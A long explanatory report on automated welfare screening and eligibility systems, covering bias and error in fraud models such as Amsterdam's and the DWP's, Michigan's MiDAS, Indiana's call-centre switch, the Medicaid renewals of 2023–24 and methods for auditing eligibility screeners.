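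In 2023 the city ran nearly 1,600 real applications through the model. Investigations increased, but those the model prompted were hardly more likely to find a problem than those caseworkers had started. The bias also returned in the opposite direction, with women 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants more likely than others.

Lighthouse Reports attributes the extra investigations to the model's cut-off, which was far too low for ordinary applicants. More than half of the training cases had warranted investigation, whereas caseworkers had flagged only about 7% of the people they dealt with. A higher cut-off would have prevented the extra investigations. Nobody has fully explained why the bias reversed, though some of the reversal may have been chance because there were so few applications.

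The city stopped the pilot in November 2023, after spending roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 on a consultant. The City of Amsterdam's *Researchworthiness*, its entry in the Dutch algorithm register, lists Smart Check as out of use. Applicants are no longer screened by an unreliable model, but caseworkers do the screening again, and the city's own test had found them to be biased too.

### The UK's model for Universal Credit advances

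Universal Credit is Britain's main means-tested benefit for people of working age. New claimants normally wait about five weeks for the first payment, and those who can't manage until then may ask for an advance. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) paid 1.4 million advances worth £0.8 billion in 2024–25. A classifier trained on the outcomes of past requests scores new requests for fraud risk, and those with high scores go to a member of staff, who approves or refuses them.

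The system has some good safeguards. Staff receive a random sample of requests along with those the model picks, and they don't know which are which. This gives the department a fair comparison, in which the model is about three times as good as random selection at finding fraud.

An internal analysis of bias by the department in February 2024 found significant differences by age, disability, marital status and nationality, according to Computer Weekly's *DWP 'fairness analysis' reveals bias in AI fraud detection system*. Campaigners obtained the analysis through a freedom of information request. The department then published a fuller assessment, *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), covering April 2024 to March 2025.

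The assessment compares how often the model refers each group to staff with how often staff then refuse the advance. If both rates are higher for a group, the department takes this as a sign that the model is working. The assessment found this pattern for claimants aged 16 to 34, compared with those aged 35 to 44. The model also referred some other age groups more often, but those referrals were less likely to be correct. It referred non-UK nationals more often than UK nationals, although staff refused referred requests from both groups at about the same rate.

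Two groups can have the same refusal rate even if entitled people in one are checked more often. Suppose the model refers 10% of one group and 5% of another, and staff refuse 30% of the referrals in each. Then 7% of the first group and 3.5% of the second are checked and found to be entitled to the money. Amsterdam's measure would detect this difference. DWP agreed that the nationality and age results called for action and said it would retrain the model, but it concluded that there was minimal concern about discrimination and kept the model running.

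That conclusion rests on limited data. The department could test only one of the nine characteristics that British equality law protects, age, because too few high-risk claimants had answered its questions about the others. The department also counts every refusal by staff as a correct referral, so if staff wrongly refuse more people in some groups, the model appears more accurate for those groups.

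The department says that people approved by staff after a referral wait a median of one day longer than those approved automatically. The median gives little information about the longest waits, and it leaves out eligible people whose requests staff refused. A refused claimant can ask again, and the decision doesn't affect the main Universal Credit claim.

The model's benefits also look smaller than they first did. The 2025 assessment says it helped cut estimated fraud in advances by more than half. Civil Service World's *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?* reports that the department's top civil servant later told MPs the model had directly saved less than £5 million in three years, from about 7,000 refused requests, so other controls must account for most of the improvement.

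Outsiders can't check much of this. DWP's public record of the model, published in December 2025, omits its design, its training data and how many people it scores. Big Brother Watch, a privacy campaign group, estimates in *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions' Rights at Risk* that the model scores around a million people a year. In August 2026 the IMA (2026), which monitors the rights of EU citizens in Britain, said classified information from DWP had satisfied it that nationality is not a risk factor in the model. This is compatible with the higher referral rate for non-UK nationals, since other features can correlate with nationality.

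### Other European fraud models

Amsterdam's caution came largely from the Dutch childcare benefit scandal. The national government had used an algorithm to build risk profiles of parents, and officials wrongly accused nearly 35,000 of them of fraud over six years. Most of the accused were migrants or the children of migrants. Many families fell into debt, and the government resigned over the scandal in 2021. The algorithm only helped choose whom to investigate. Its bad selections led to disaster because the repayment rules were harsh and officials applied them to small mistakes.

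Rotterdam scored its welfare recipients between 2017 and 2021, according to *rotterdam risk score*, a web page about the model. Those with the highest scores faced investigation. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* describes a ranking that took account of people's clothing and fluency in Dutch and picked out single mothers with migrant backgrounds. The city acknowledged that it had never tested whether the model flagged vulnerable groups more often, and it no longer uses the model.

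**Denmark** pays supplements to some pensioners and parents who live alone. An algorithm called Really Single is used to predict who secretly has a partner, partly from "unusual" living patterns, according to Amnesty International's account of its research, published by the investigative journalism network GIJN. Using such patterns is likely to flag families who share homes in ways that are less common among Danes. One person under investigation told Amnesty it was like "sitting at the end of the gun".

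In **Sweden** in 2024, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet investigated a model that the social insurance agency used to check parents who claimed pay for days at home with a sick child. They found that the model wrongly flagged women, people with foreign backgrounds and people on low incomes more often than others.

France's family benefits agency, CNAF, also scores recipients, and it told Lighthouse Reports that it had never audited its model for bias. Campaigners have taken the agency to court, arguing that the model discriminates against disabled people and those with low incomes. A model can easily do this even if nobody intends it to, because many benefits for these groups have complicated rules and therefore more errors.

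### Michigan's automated fraud findings

In most of these European systems, a staff member at least looked at the case before anyone lost money. Michigan removed that step for many unemployment claims when it introduced the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) in 2013. Unemployment insurance is not means-tested, but MiDAS relied on the same kind of quarterly wage records that Medicaid agencies use.

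MiDAS compared claimants' reports with their employers' reports, and it could spread a quarter's wages evenly over the weeks. Someone who earned $3,900 in January, lost the job and claimed benefits in March would appear to have earned $300 in every week of the quarter, including the weeks on benefits. The system then sent a questionnaire, often to an online account that the person no longer used. If the person didn't answer within ten days, the system could record a finding of fraud without anyone reviewing the case. The state then demanded the money back, with a penalty of up to four times the amount.

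Michigan falsely accused about 40,000 people in this way, according to the Pulitzer Center. The state later reviewed more than 22,000 findings that MiDAS had made with no human involvement and found that 93% were wrong. In 2022 it agreed to pay $20 million to settle a lawsuit by people whose money it had taken.

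## Who loses benefits under automated screening

Michigan learned how often MiDAS was wrong by reviewing the system's past findings. Medicaid and SNAP agencies seldom reopen the cases of people who leave their rolls, so researchers have to use enrolment records, tax data and surveys to work out who these people are and whether they still qualify. The most thorough such study is about Indiana, which began replacing local caseworkers with call centres and a computerised queue in 2007. The largest body of data comes from the Medicaid renewals of 2023 and 2024, when more than 25 million people lost coverage.

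### Indiana's switch from caseworkers to IBM

In December 2006 Indiana gave IBM a ten-year, $1.3 billion contract to process applications and renewals for SNAP, Medicaid and the cash welfare programme TANF. Officials wanted less fraud, lower costs and an easier way to apply. Until then, each family had its own caseworker at a local office who helped with the forms. Under IBM, people applied online or by phone, and a computer queued each task for the next available worker. The state still made the final decision on eligibility.

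The call centres soon fell behind. Callers had to explain their situation to a new operator every time. By early 2009, about 283,000 documents had gone missing. A single missing document could lead to a denial, and the notices never explained what was wrong. According to court papers, a woman with terminal cancer lost her benefits after she missed her renewal interview because she was in hospital, even though she phoned to explain.

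Indiana stopped the rollout in January 2009, when the system covered 59 of the state's 92 counties, and decided that December to end the contract. Wu and Meyer compared enrolment in those 59 counties with enrolment in the counties that had kept their caseworkers, leaving out the two most populous, which were unlike the rest. For example, if enrolment rose from 100 to 120 in the counties with caseworkers but only to 102 in IBM's counties, the estimated loss would be 15%. The researchers used state records on nearly 3 million recipients, linked to tax data that showed their incomes before the change.

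This comparison works only if the two groups of counties would have followed similar trends without the switch. Their SNAP enrolment had followed similar trends for 18 years, and their unemployment rates continued to do so through the recession that began soon after the switch. Social Security and Medicare, which IBM didn't handle, showed no similar fall.

| Effect in IBM's counties, relative to the others | SNAP | Cash aid (TANF) | Medicaid |
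|---|---|---|---|
| Enrolment after one year | −15% | −24% | −4% |
| Average over three years | −10% | −19% | −3% |
| Four years after the system ended | −3% (may be chance) | No difference | −2% |
| Extra share of recipients leaving each month | 0.74 points | 1.05 points | 0.04 points (may be chance) |

Losses differed between programmes mainly because people had to prove their eligibility more often for some than for others. Families on cash aid had to do so every six months and report every change of income in between. SNAP households renewed every six to twelve months, and Medicaid enrollees usually once a year. To check whether the programmes served different people, Wu and Meyer looked at those who had all three benefits before the switch. Over three years, cash aid enrolment in this group fell by 11.5%, SNAP by 4.2% and Medicaid hardly at all. These people dealt with the same call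 centres for all three programmes, but enrolment fell most in the one that required the most frequent renewals. This suggests that more people may lose Medicaid when six-month renewals start in January 2027.

The declines in SNAP and cash aid were about 50% larger in counties with above-median poverty than in otherwise similar counties. Wu and Meyer suggest that the poorer counties were less able to cope with the new burdens, though they didn't test this directly. Losses were also larger where unemployment was low, perhaps because more recipients there had wages to document.

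The Medicaid loss was the smallest at first but lasted the longest. Cash aid recovered because few families stay on it for long, so within a few years most recipients had joined after IBM left. Medicaid enrollees normally stay longer, and some of those who lost coverage may never have come back. The Medicaid estimates are the least certain. The three-year fall in enrollment is only marginally significant, and it could be chance once the analysis accounts for other things that counties in the same region had in common.

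### Who stayed away and who dropped out

Wu and Meyer's most original finding is that the system excluded different people at application than at renewal. New SNAP recipients in IBM's counties had past incomes 8.9% lower than the comparison would predict and were 6.7% more likely to be disabled, so the applicants who no longer got in were the better-off ones. People who left SNAP also had incomes 7.9% lower than expected and were 5.1% more likely to be disabled, which means renewal was removing people who would normally have stayed.

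Poor families dropped out of SNAP under the new system, but the recipients who remained were slightly poorer on average than recipients had been before. Looking only at those who remained would therefore make the system appear to direct help to those who needed it most. The results for cash aid and Medicaid mostly point the same way but are less precise.

Economists have two theories about such burdens, and Indiana gave some support to both. In the older one, a tedious application is a useful filter. Suppose a benefit is worth *B* to someone, applying takes *t* hours, an hour of that person's time is worth *w*, and *h* is the cost of stress and confusion. The person applies if

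*B* > *w* × *t* + *h*.

A part-time worker who values her time at $20 an hour won't spend six hours applying for $100 in benefits, but an unemployed man who values his at $5 an hour will spend six hours applying for $290. The form screens out the person who needs help less, without anyone having to investigate either applicant.

The other theory concerns *h*, which the older theory treats as small or about the same for everyone. Illness, poor reading skills and constant worry about money make forms harder to complete, and they are more common among people in need. If the unemployed man is severely depressed, the same application may be as much of a burden to him as losing $300, so he doesn't apply either.

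According to Wu and Meyer, many first-time applicants are only briefly short of money and can get by without the benefit, while people who reach a renewal tend to have depended on it for longer. A burden at renewal therefore falls more often on someone who can't cope with it.

Other research on SNAP partly fits this pattern. Wu and Meyer cite a 2019 experiment by Amy Finkelstein and Matthew Notowidigdo, who found that the burdens of applying improved targeting among first-time applicants. *Program Recertification Costs* (Homonoff and Somerville, 2021) studied renewals by comparing households that the agency had assigned earlier and later interview dates. A later date leaves less time to reschedule a missed interview, but is unrelated to whether a household qualifies. Later dates cut the rate of successful renewal by 22%. Most of the households that failed to renew soon re-enrolled, but a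 quarter stayed off SNAP for more than a year. Those who lost benefits because of a late date were as needy as the average participant, so the process did not screen out less needy households.

Evidence from California is more favourable to this kind of screening. Unrath (2021) studied the periodic reports that SNAP households there must file and found that ineligible households and those with higher earnings were the most likely to leave in a reporting month. Yet most of the households that left appeared to have incomes within the limit both before and after leaving. Both findings can hold because most recipients are eligible. Suppose 900 of 1,000 households qualify, and a reporting requirement removes 10% of the eligible households and 40% of the ineligible ones. It would remove 90 eligible households and 40 ineligible ones, so more than two-thirds of those removed would be eligible.

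Indiana's system may have been harder on the poor because it was failing. When reporting works normally, households that know they earn too much have little reason to send in a report. In Indiana, people could send in every document and still lose their benefits because the documents went missing. Those with a car, a scanner and time for phone calls had a better chance of correcting the mistake. Unrath himself concludes that requiring reports less often would be an efficient way to raise participation.

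### The Medicaid renewals of 2023 and 2024

After the pandemic pause, states had to recheck nearly everyone on Medicaid. *Medicaid and Children's Health Insurance* (2025), by the federal audit office GAO, covers 89.0 million renewals that states completed between March 2023 and September 2024. States ended coverage in 26.8 million of them, or 30%, and 69% of those terminations were procedural. Total enrolment fell by only 14.7 million, because other people joined and some who had lost coverage returned.

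The share of disenrolments that were procedural is a poor guide to how much harm a state did. That share was 85% in North Carolina and 68% in Texas, but North Carolina disenrolled only 13% of the people it checked, while Texas disenrolled 53%. Procedural disenrolments therefore affected 11% of everyone checked in North Carolina and 36% in Texas.

The records also don't show how many of these people still qualified. *Health Characteristics of Adults Unable to Complete Medicaid Renewal During the Unwinding Period* (Soni and Blackburn, 2025) instead uses the Census Bureau's Household Pulse Survey, which asked people who had left Medicaid why they left. The study covers about 131,000 current and former enrollees aged 19 to 64.

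| Reason for losing Medicaid | State records, all ages | Survey, ages 19–64 |
|---|---|---|
| Paperwork | 69% | 13.5% |
| No longer eligible | 31% | 52.6% |
| Chose to leave | – | 20.7% |

Much of the gap comes from what each source counts. A state records a procedural disenrolment whenever a required step is missing, including when someone with a new job throws the form away. The survey counts only people who tried to stay enrolled and couldn't finish the renewal, so it misses anyone who never received the letter or wrongly believed they earned too much. Soni and Blackburn warn that the survey understates procedural losses. The state figure certainly overstates wrongful exclusion, and the true number lies in a very wide range.

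People who return within months of losing coverage were probably eligible all along. CMS found that 14% of people who lost full coverage between April and December 2023 had re-enrolled by March 2024. In a KFF survey, 47% had re-enrolled, according to the National Health Law Program's *Racial disparities persist during the unwinding of the Medicaid continuous coverage requirement*. CMS's figure is lower partly because some people in its count had only three months to return.

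In a survey of low-income households in four Southern states, nearly half of the adults who had left Medicaid were uninsured about six months after renewals resumed (*Coverage and Access Changes During Medicaid Unwinding*).

### Race, age, language and disability

**Race.** The most widely quoted comparison also comes from the Household Pulse Survey. In a study of answers from March to October 2023, Black and Hispanic adults had about twice the odds of White adults of reporting that they lost Medicaid because they couldn't complete the renewal, according to CIDRAP, a health news service at the University of Minnesota. The odds ratios were 2.19 and 2.08 after adjustment for other differences. If 2% of White enrollees reported this, a ratio of 2.19 would mean that about 4.3% of similar Black enrollees did.

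In Maryland's state records, White enrollees were among the groups most likely to lose coverage for any reason, and about 25% or more of those checked lost it. But more than 64% of Black people's losses were procedural, compared with less than 58% of White people's, because the state more often found White enrollees ineligible. These shares don't prove that Black enrollees faced a higher risk of procedural loss, since that risk also depends on what share of each group lost coverage overall. If a state removes 20% of one group and 65% of those removals are procedural, 13% of the group lose coverage over paperwork. If it removes 25% of another group and 57% of those removals are procedural, about 14% do.

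Records from community health centres, which treat many low-income patients, provide a third kind of evidence. *Unwinding of Continuous Medicaid Coverage Among Patients at Community Health Centers* found that American Indian and Alaska Native adults had 2.17 times the odds of White adults of losing Medicaid. The ratios were 1.13 for Black adults and 1.19 for Hispanic adults, while Asian adults had lower odds than White adults. A companion study, *Unwinding of Continuous Medicaid Coverage Among Pediatric Community Health Center Patients*, also found higher odds for American Indian and Alaska Native children. These results differ from the survey's partly because the clinics counted every kind of coverage loss.

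Together, the sources indicate that Black and Hispanic enrollees likely had more trouble with the renewal process, though the estimate of twice the odds may be too high. National records can't resolve the question because states didn't have to report results by race and most did not.

*Medicaid Eligibility Loss Among Dual-Eligible Beneficiaries* (Ma, Roberts and colleagues, 2024) studied people who have both Medicare and Medicaid. It found that racial differences in losing Medicaid largely disappeared while states paused renewals and weren't removing people. The break from paperwork probably explains part of this, but the pause also protected people who had become ineligible, so racial differences caused by changes in income would have disappeared too.

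**Age.** In CMS's analysis of April to December 2023, more than half of enrollees aged 19 to 23 who had been in a children's eligibility group lost full coverage, a higher share than in any other group. Much of this loss occurred because the legal income limits are lower for adults than for children. Young adults also move more often and so miss more letters, but the CMS figures don't separate the two causes.

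**Language.** New York compared enrollees by the language they had chosen for letters. More than 33% of those who chose French Creole, Nepali or Japanese lost coverage, compared with 16% to 18% of those who chose Arabic, Swahili or Somali and 30% of enrollees statewide. These percentages include people whose incomes had risen, and help from community groups may have varied among language groups.

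How people hear about renewals may matter as much as translation. *Medicaid Unwinding Experiences in Dual-Eligible Older Adults*, a survey of older people with both Medicare and Medicaid, found that 54% of White respondents had heard from their state Medicaid agency that renewals were resuming. Only 25% of Hispanic respondents had, and more of them had heard from family or friends. The survey also found that 12.8% of Black respondents had problems with their latest renewal, compared with 4.7% of White respondents.

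**Disability.** Official records and surveys appear to conflict on whether people with disabilities are more likely to lose coverage. In CMS's analysis, people enrolled because of a disability were the least likely to lose full coverage, at 7%, and the rate was 3% among those receiving care at home. But Soni and Blackburn found that adults who couldn't complete a renewal were more likely than current enrollees to have serious difficulty seeing, hearing or remembering, though less likely to have trouble walking. The gap for seeing was 2.0 percentage points, compared with a rate of 6.2% among current enrollees.

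The two sources define disability differently. Someone in an official disability group has a condition that the state has already recognised, and often has a relative or care worker who helps with forms. If a cashier with failing eyesight qualifies through low income alone, the state counts them as an ordinary adult and sends them the standard letter. Medicaid's records therefore don't identify the disabled people who are most at risk from paperwork requirements.

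Soni and Blackburn also found more anxiety, depression and hunger among people who couldn't finish the renewal. This fits the theory that people who are already struggling have more trouble with administrative burdens, but they were surveyed afterwards, so losing insurance could have caused the anxiety.

Studies also disagree on whether people who use more health care are less likely to lose coverage. *Loss of Medicaid Coverage During the Renewal Process* followed people who faced a renewal a year after enrolling, and one in five lost coverage. Those who had used the most care were 34 percentage points less likely to lose it. The filter theory would predict this, since they had the most to lose and clinics had a reason to help them. Among the community health centre patients, however, those with the most visits had almost twice the odds of losing Medicaid. The clinics' data may explain this,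 because a clinic finds out that a patient has become uninsured only if the patient comes back.

In the same study, people with incomes under a quarter of the poverty level returned to Medicaid no faster than others after losing it, although few of them can have found other insurance.

### How a missed call becomes a denial

Indiana's call centres had overwhelmed phone lines, and more recently so did Missouri's. SNAP applicants must complete an interview within 30 days of applying. Missouri sends them a letter telling them to phone the call centre within five days of applying, rather than giving them an appointment. It then warns those who haven't called, and denies those who haven't completed the interview by the 30-day deadline. Such procedural denials made up nearly half of all its denials.

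*Due Process on Hold* (Daw, Pache and Zhou, 2026) models four Missouri call centres using daily figures from court documents. At one of the busy centres, 52 workers spent about 22 minutes on each call. In a nine-hour day they could answer at most about 1,280 calls (52 × 540 / 21.9), but more than 2,900 came in. Callers who got through had waited almost two hours on average.

Daw and colleagues estimate that only about 620 of those daily calls came from people newly seeking benefits. The rest came mostly from people who were calling back after hanging up, had to supply more information, or were due to renew their benefits. A staff shortage therefore creates more calls, which make the shortage worse.

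A simplified calculation shows the effect on applicants. Suppose callers give up on 57% of calls, about the rate at the busier centres, and 80% of those callers try again. Each attempt then leads to another with probability 0.57 × 0.8 = 0.456, so the average person makes 1 / (1 − 0.456) ≈ 1.8 calls. About 21% never reach anyone. The call centre records their calls as abandoned, and the SNAP statistics list them as people who failed to complete an interview. Neither record shows whether they were eligible.

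Federal guidance on staffing SNAP call centres mentions a standard formula, Erlang-A, which assumes that callers who hang up never call back. That may be reasonable for a shop, whose customers can go elsewhere. For the centre with 52 workers, the formula gives a need for 125 to bring the average wait under a minute, while the model with repeat calls gives 194. Missouri estimated that it was short of at least 150 workers. According to the model, hiring 50 workers and halving the length of each call would also meet that target, and making people renew less often would help.

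These numbers depend on assumptions about how soon and how often people call back, because Missouri didn't record either. The model also can't calculate one person's chance of getting through within 30 days. Its comparisons between remedies are more reliable than its exact staffing figures.

Letting applicants call for their interview when it suits them can work well if there are enough staff to answer. Daw and colleagues cite a field experiment in Los Angeles in which these flexible interviews raised approvals by 6%. In another, in Boulder County, Colorado, text-message reminders made people 10% more likely to complete the interview than reminders by post. Missouri used a system similar to the one in Los Angeles but had too few staff to answer the calls.

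### When automation keeps people covered

The strongest evidence in favour of automation comes from states that repaired their ex parte renewals, in which the state relies on records it already has. In 2023 and early 2024, a team of six from the U.S. Digital Service visited eight states, checked how the software applied the renewal rules, and looked for places where it dropped people unnecessarily. Luke Farrell, who worked on the project, describes some of the faults in *Lessons from Pandemic Medicaid Automation for Work Requirements*. One system calculated yearly income by multiplying quarterly income by 12. A single adult earning $4,500 a quarter makes $18,000 a year and qualifies in an expansion state, but this system would calculate $54,000.

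Farrell and four colleagues then estimated the effect in California, New York, South Carolina and Wisconsin, compared with other states. Their Health Affairs article covers March 2023 to March 2024, according to TechTarget's *Study: Auto-renewals in Medicaid prevented coverage losses*. Ex parte renewals rose by 21.6 percentage points and renewals of all kinds by 7.7 points, while procedural denials fell by 8.3 points.

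Total renewals rose by only about a third as much as automatic ones, so roughly two in three of the people whom the repairs moved to automatic renewal would have kept their coverage anyway by returning a form. For them, the repairs only reduced paperwork, both their own and the state's. The remaining third would have lost their insurance without the repairs. In a state with a million renewals, that is about 77,000 people.

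Farrell had helped run the project he was evaluating, and the states in it had fallen behind, so they might have caught up somewhat without help. The study accounted for each state's policies and earlier trends, and the speed of the change makes chance an unlikely explanation. Hawaii's rate rose by 15% in the month after it removed some unnecessary blocks. The published figures don't show how many of the extra renewals went to people who were no longer eligible.

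USDS's own account, *Cutting red tape for Americans renewing health coverage and government workers*, estimates that the changes would save state workers more than two million hours in 2024. Keeping eligible people enrolled also saves money, because many who lose coverage soon re-enrol, and re-enrolling someone costs more than renewing them, according to researchers quoted in the Ford School's *Automatic Medicaid renewals increase coverage, reduce procedural denials*.

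Five of the six states that removed the smallest share of people in 2023 and 2024 completed more than 65% of their renewals automatically (ex parte). The sixth, Maine, completed only 27% that way, but it had stopped procedural disenrolments for a year. Pennsylvania and Texas automated only 7% and 11% of renewals, yet Pennsylvania removed 28% of the people it checked, while Texas removed 53%. The gap is partly because Texas hasn't expanded Medicaid and began with people who were likely to be ineligible. Even so, Pennsylvania's result suggests that a state can keep most people covered using forms if the forms reach people and someone processes them.

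Automation can also harm enrollees when states use it to look for reasons to end coverage. A data match can renew someone's coverage without a letter, but if it raises doubts about their eligibility, they get an extra one. The Georgetown University Center for Children and Families says data from SNAP and similar programmes make income checks more accurate, but warns that repeated checks during the year, with little time to reply, can increase procedural disenrolments.

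### Software, paperwork and the gap in the evidence

Wu and Meyer's study of Indiana measures the combined effect of changes in how people got help, sent documents and reached a worker. It can't show how much of the loss came from the phones, the scanning or the missing caseworkers. The study isn't evidence about eligibility code, although Indiana is often cited as a case of an algorithm cutting people off, because the eligibility law was the same in both groups of counties and the state still made the decisions. Missouri's problem was also one of access. The rules in its software were correct, but people couldn't get interviews.

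The Health Affairs study comes closer to isolating the effect of software, because the team's main task was correcting the renewal code. But the team also rewrote notices and envelopes, so the code alone doesn't account for the 8.3-point fall in procedural denials. Nobody has measured how many of the procedural losses nationally in 2023 and 2024 began with a software fault. Thirty states were carrying out ex parte renewals incorrectly in September 2023, according to KFF figures quoted by TechTarget, but the count of procedural losses doesn't separate out people who lost coverage after a state sent them a form by mistake.

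A state could separate the causes of lost coverage by running its old cases through the corrected program. If the program would have renewed someone from the records, the software caused the loss. If the records were insufficient but a later check shows that the person qualified, paperwork caused it. People who no longer met the eligibility limits lost coverage because of the law.

There is no comparable evidence for classifiers that learn from past cases. No Medicaid agency is known to decide eligibility with one, so no study has followed the people it refused, and the experiments on census data measure agreement with past enrolment. The disparities found in renewals arose from letters, phones and databases, so classifiers would not necessarily produce them. But a classifier could still reproduce them if its labels come from enrolment records, which now include the roughly 18.5 million procedural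 disenrolments of 2023 and 2024.

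## How screening systems are audited

An auditor of a screening system needs to know the correct decision in each case. When the software applies rules set out in law, an outsider can run test families through it and compare each result with the statute. Home-care formulas have no comparable standard, so an auditor can mostly show only who would gain or lose from them. To learn how many real people an agency has wrongly refused, someone has to reopen their cases, and agencies put more effort into checking payments than refusals.

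### Testing a screener with simulated households

Many agencies offer online screeners, short forms that predict whether a household qualifies for benefits, to help people decide whether to fill in the full application. Errors in these screeners are hard to catch. People who are told they don't qualify may never apply, and they can't appeal the prediction because it isn't an official decision. Some screeners also erase the household's details afterwards.

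Escher and Banovic (2020), in *Exposing Error in Poverty Management Technology*, developed a four-step method for testing eligibility screening tools without seeing their code. They tried it in September 2019 on "Do I Qualify?", a screener on Pennsylvania's benefits website, after the state refused to give them the source code.

1. They generated 68,983 test households from the Census Bureau's 2017 survey of Pennsylvania. The survey lacked four facts that the screener asks for, such as a household's total savings and other assets, so they estimated these from other sources.
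2. A script typed each household into the website, clicked through the pages and recorded the predictions. It ran at most ten sessions at once, to avoid slowing the site for real users.
3. A researcher with degrees in law and computer science went through hundreds of pages of statutes and manuals and wrote the rules for each benefit as a program.
4. They ran the same households through this program and examined the cases where its answer differed from the screener's.

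Software testers often choose inputs that exercise every branch of the code, even if those inputs are unlikely in practice. Escher and Banovic used realistic households because these also show roughly how many people an error might affect.

| Benefit | Households the screener called eligible | Eligible under the coded law | Main errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subsidised child care | 0 | 3,198 to 4,641 (4.6% to 6.7%) | Refused everyone |
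| SNAP | 21,071 (30.5%) | 21,568 to 26,945 (31.3% to 39.1%) | Counted the wages of schoolchildren |
| Free or cheaper school meals | 4,230 (6.1%) | 3,310 (4.8%) | Approved some families with very high incomes |
| Cash aid (TANF) | 2,266 (3.3%) | – | Refused grandparents raising grandchildren |
| Health coverage | 68,603 (99.4%) | – | Sent people over 65 to the wrong programme |

For child care, the lower figure counts only families in which every parent has a job or a disability. The higher figure also counts families in which a parent might start work if the family had child care. The screener rejected all of these families. Escher and Banovic then entered ten eligible families by hand, in case their script was at fault, and the screener rejected all ten.

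The SNAP error was smaller and harder to spot. In one test family of four, the parents earned $39,000 a year and their 16-year-old son earned $5,000. The income limit was $41,200, and the law doesn't count a schoolchild's wages, so the family qualified. The screener rejected the family but approved it when a researcher changed the son's income to zero. In all, the screener missed at least 497 eligible households, or 2.3% of those that qualified under the narrower of two readings of the SNAP rules.

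With school meals, by contrast, the screener approved 939 households that didn't qualify, including a family of five with an income of $828,500, and missed only 19 that did. Sixteen of those 19 had foster children, and the form has no question about fostering.

Escher and Banovic argue that a screener should err on the side of telling people to apply, because filling out an unnecessary form harms them less than missing a benefit. The health coverage screener did this, but it approved 99.4% of households, so its results gave them little information.

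The method tests only rules with a single correct reading, such as an income limit. It couldn't settle, for example, whether someone's arthritis makes them medically frail. It also depends on the researchers' own code being correct. Pennsylvania's cash aid manual still described a programme that the state had abolished the month before the test, and a less careful reader would have included it in the code.

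The test also can't detect bad records, because it treats every household's details as true. Dana, the delivery driver in the earlier examples, would pass a correctly coded screener with her real income of $1,300 a month, but the state could still refuse her after finding her old warehouse wages. Real users also misread questions. The Pennsylvania form didn't explain whom SNAP counts as one household, so someone might list a housemate who buys food separately and whose income pushes the total over the limit. The audit also doesn't show how many people gave up after a wrong prediction.

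An agency could use the same method on its actual eligibility system, where it has access to the code and can run millions of cases. A test family with one eligible child and two ineligible parents would probably have exposed the household-level renewal fault that many states discovered only in 2023.

### Missouri's home-care formula before launch

Osman and colleagues ran the same person's details through the home-care eligibility formulas of five jurisdictions and got significantly different results. For instance, someone who needs limited help with three daily activities qualifies in New Jersey but gets only three of the nine points required in Washington, D.C.

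An auditor can compare a new eligibility formula with the old one to identify who the new one would cut off, though the comparison can't show which formula is right. Advocates in Missouri did this before the new formula took effect.

In 2017, Missouri's legislature raised the score needed for home care from 21 points to 24 to save money. Officials then worried that people who needed help were losing it, and began to redesign the scoring. The state released a draft in December 2018 and asked home-care providers and others to assist, according to Missouri Medicaid Audit and Compliance (2018), the state unit that oversees Medicaid providers. By contrast, Upturn's *Comments on Medicaid administration technology* points out that Arkansas had introduced its formula without input from recipients or advocates.

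The Missouri formula is a series of if-then rules that award points for answers to an assessor's questionnaire. Under the Missouri Department of Health and Senior Services' *Draft LOC Algorithm 2.2* (2020), a person with no discernible consciousness qualifies automatically, while most other answers only add points to a total. *A Toolkit for Providers and Participants to Understand Missouri's New Eligibility Process* (Legal Services of Eastern Missouri and Benefits Tech Advocacy Hub, 2024) reports that the final version uses 39 of more than 250 questions. Advocates who read the draft rules struggled to tell how many people would not qualify.

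Upturn and Legal Services of Eastern Missouri tested the first draft of Missouri's eligibility formula on a sample of assessment data. They found that it would disqualify as many as 66% of the people then eligible, Osman and colleagues report. The state hadn't intended cuts that large. It hired the consultancy Mercer to audit version 2.2, which would have disqualified 19%, and then revised the formula again. The state estimated that the final version, 2.3, would disqualify 8% to 9%, but it didn't have it audited.

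These percentages measure change from the old rules, so they don't show how many of the people losing care needed it. Osman and colleagues at Upturn think the successive drafts show the state searching for an acceptable number of cuts. The record fits that view, but testing a first draft is also a good way to find mistakes in it.

Projections from old assessments can also be wrong because assessors and recipients respond to new rules. After Missouri raised the threshold in 2017, the state reassessed 5,500 people, and 74% received higher scores that kept them in the programme, according to the public radio station KCUR. Some recipients may have become frailer, and some assessors may have scored more generously to protect their clients.

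Starting in October 2021, Missouri scored people under both the old and new formulas and accepted anyone who qualified under either. This gave advocates better evidence than a projection, because they could see which of their clients would fail under the new formula alone. One was a 70-year-old woman who had had a stroke, weighed under 100 pounds and received 40 hours of help a week.

KBIA's *Missourians with disabilities and seniors could lose at-home care* (2024) reports that when the old scoring ended in October 2024, the state said 7,818 of the roughly 68,000 people in the programme were at risk of losing care. That is about 11%, somewhat more than the earlier estimate. Another 7,708 people had gained eligibility through the new formula since 2021, so an audit of total enrolment alone would have shown almost no change.

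One part of the formula does have to meet a legal standard. Missouri's level-of-care regulations cover both nursing homes and home care, but Osman and colleagues found that the home-care formula applies them more narrowly. The regulations award points for the therapy a person needs and receives, while the formula counts sessions in the past seven days. Someone who is supposed to have weekly therapy but missed last week's appointment may get no points from the formula and three from the nursing-home assessment.

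### What official error rates count

Medicaid's official improper payment rate comes from a CMS programme called Payment Error Rate Measurement (PERM), which measures agencies' errors in real cases rather than a formula's performance on test data. Using PERM, CMS estimated that improper eligibility decisions accounted for 8% of federal Medicaid payments in 2019, or about $32.3 billion (Sigaud, Bjoerkheim and Melo, 2024, *The Hidden Subsidy of the Affordable Care Act*).

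A payment can count as improper even when the person qualifies, for example if a caseworker approves an eligible mother but doesn't keep proof of her income. KFF attributes 77% of improper payments in 2025 to such gaps, which leaves about 1.4% of spending for all other errors. Some people with incomplete files were surely ineligible, so payments to ineligible people could be well above 1.4% of spending.

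Federal auditors have also examined samples of enrollees. Sigaud and colleagues cite audits from 2018 and 2019 in California, New York and Colorado, which suggest that up to 28.3% of people recorded as expansion adults may not have belonged in that group. Many of them could have been eligible for Medicaid on other grounds. Such errors can still raise federal spending, because in 2019 the federal government paid 93% of the costs of expansion adults but between 50% and 76% for most other enrollees. If a state that normally gets 50% records a disabled man as an expansion adult and his care costs $10,000, the federal government pays $4,300 too much, even though he is entitled to Medicaid.

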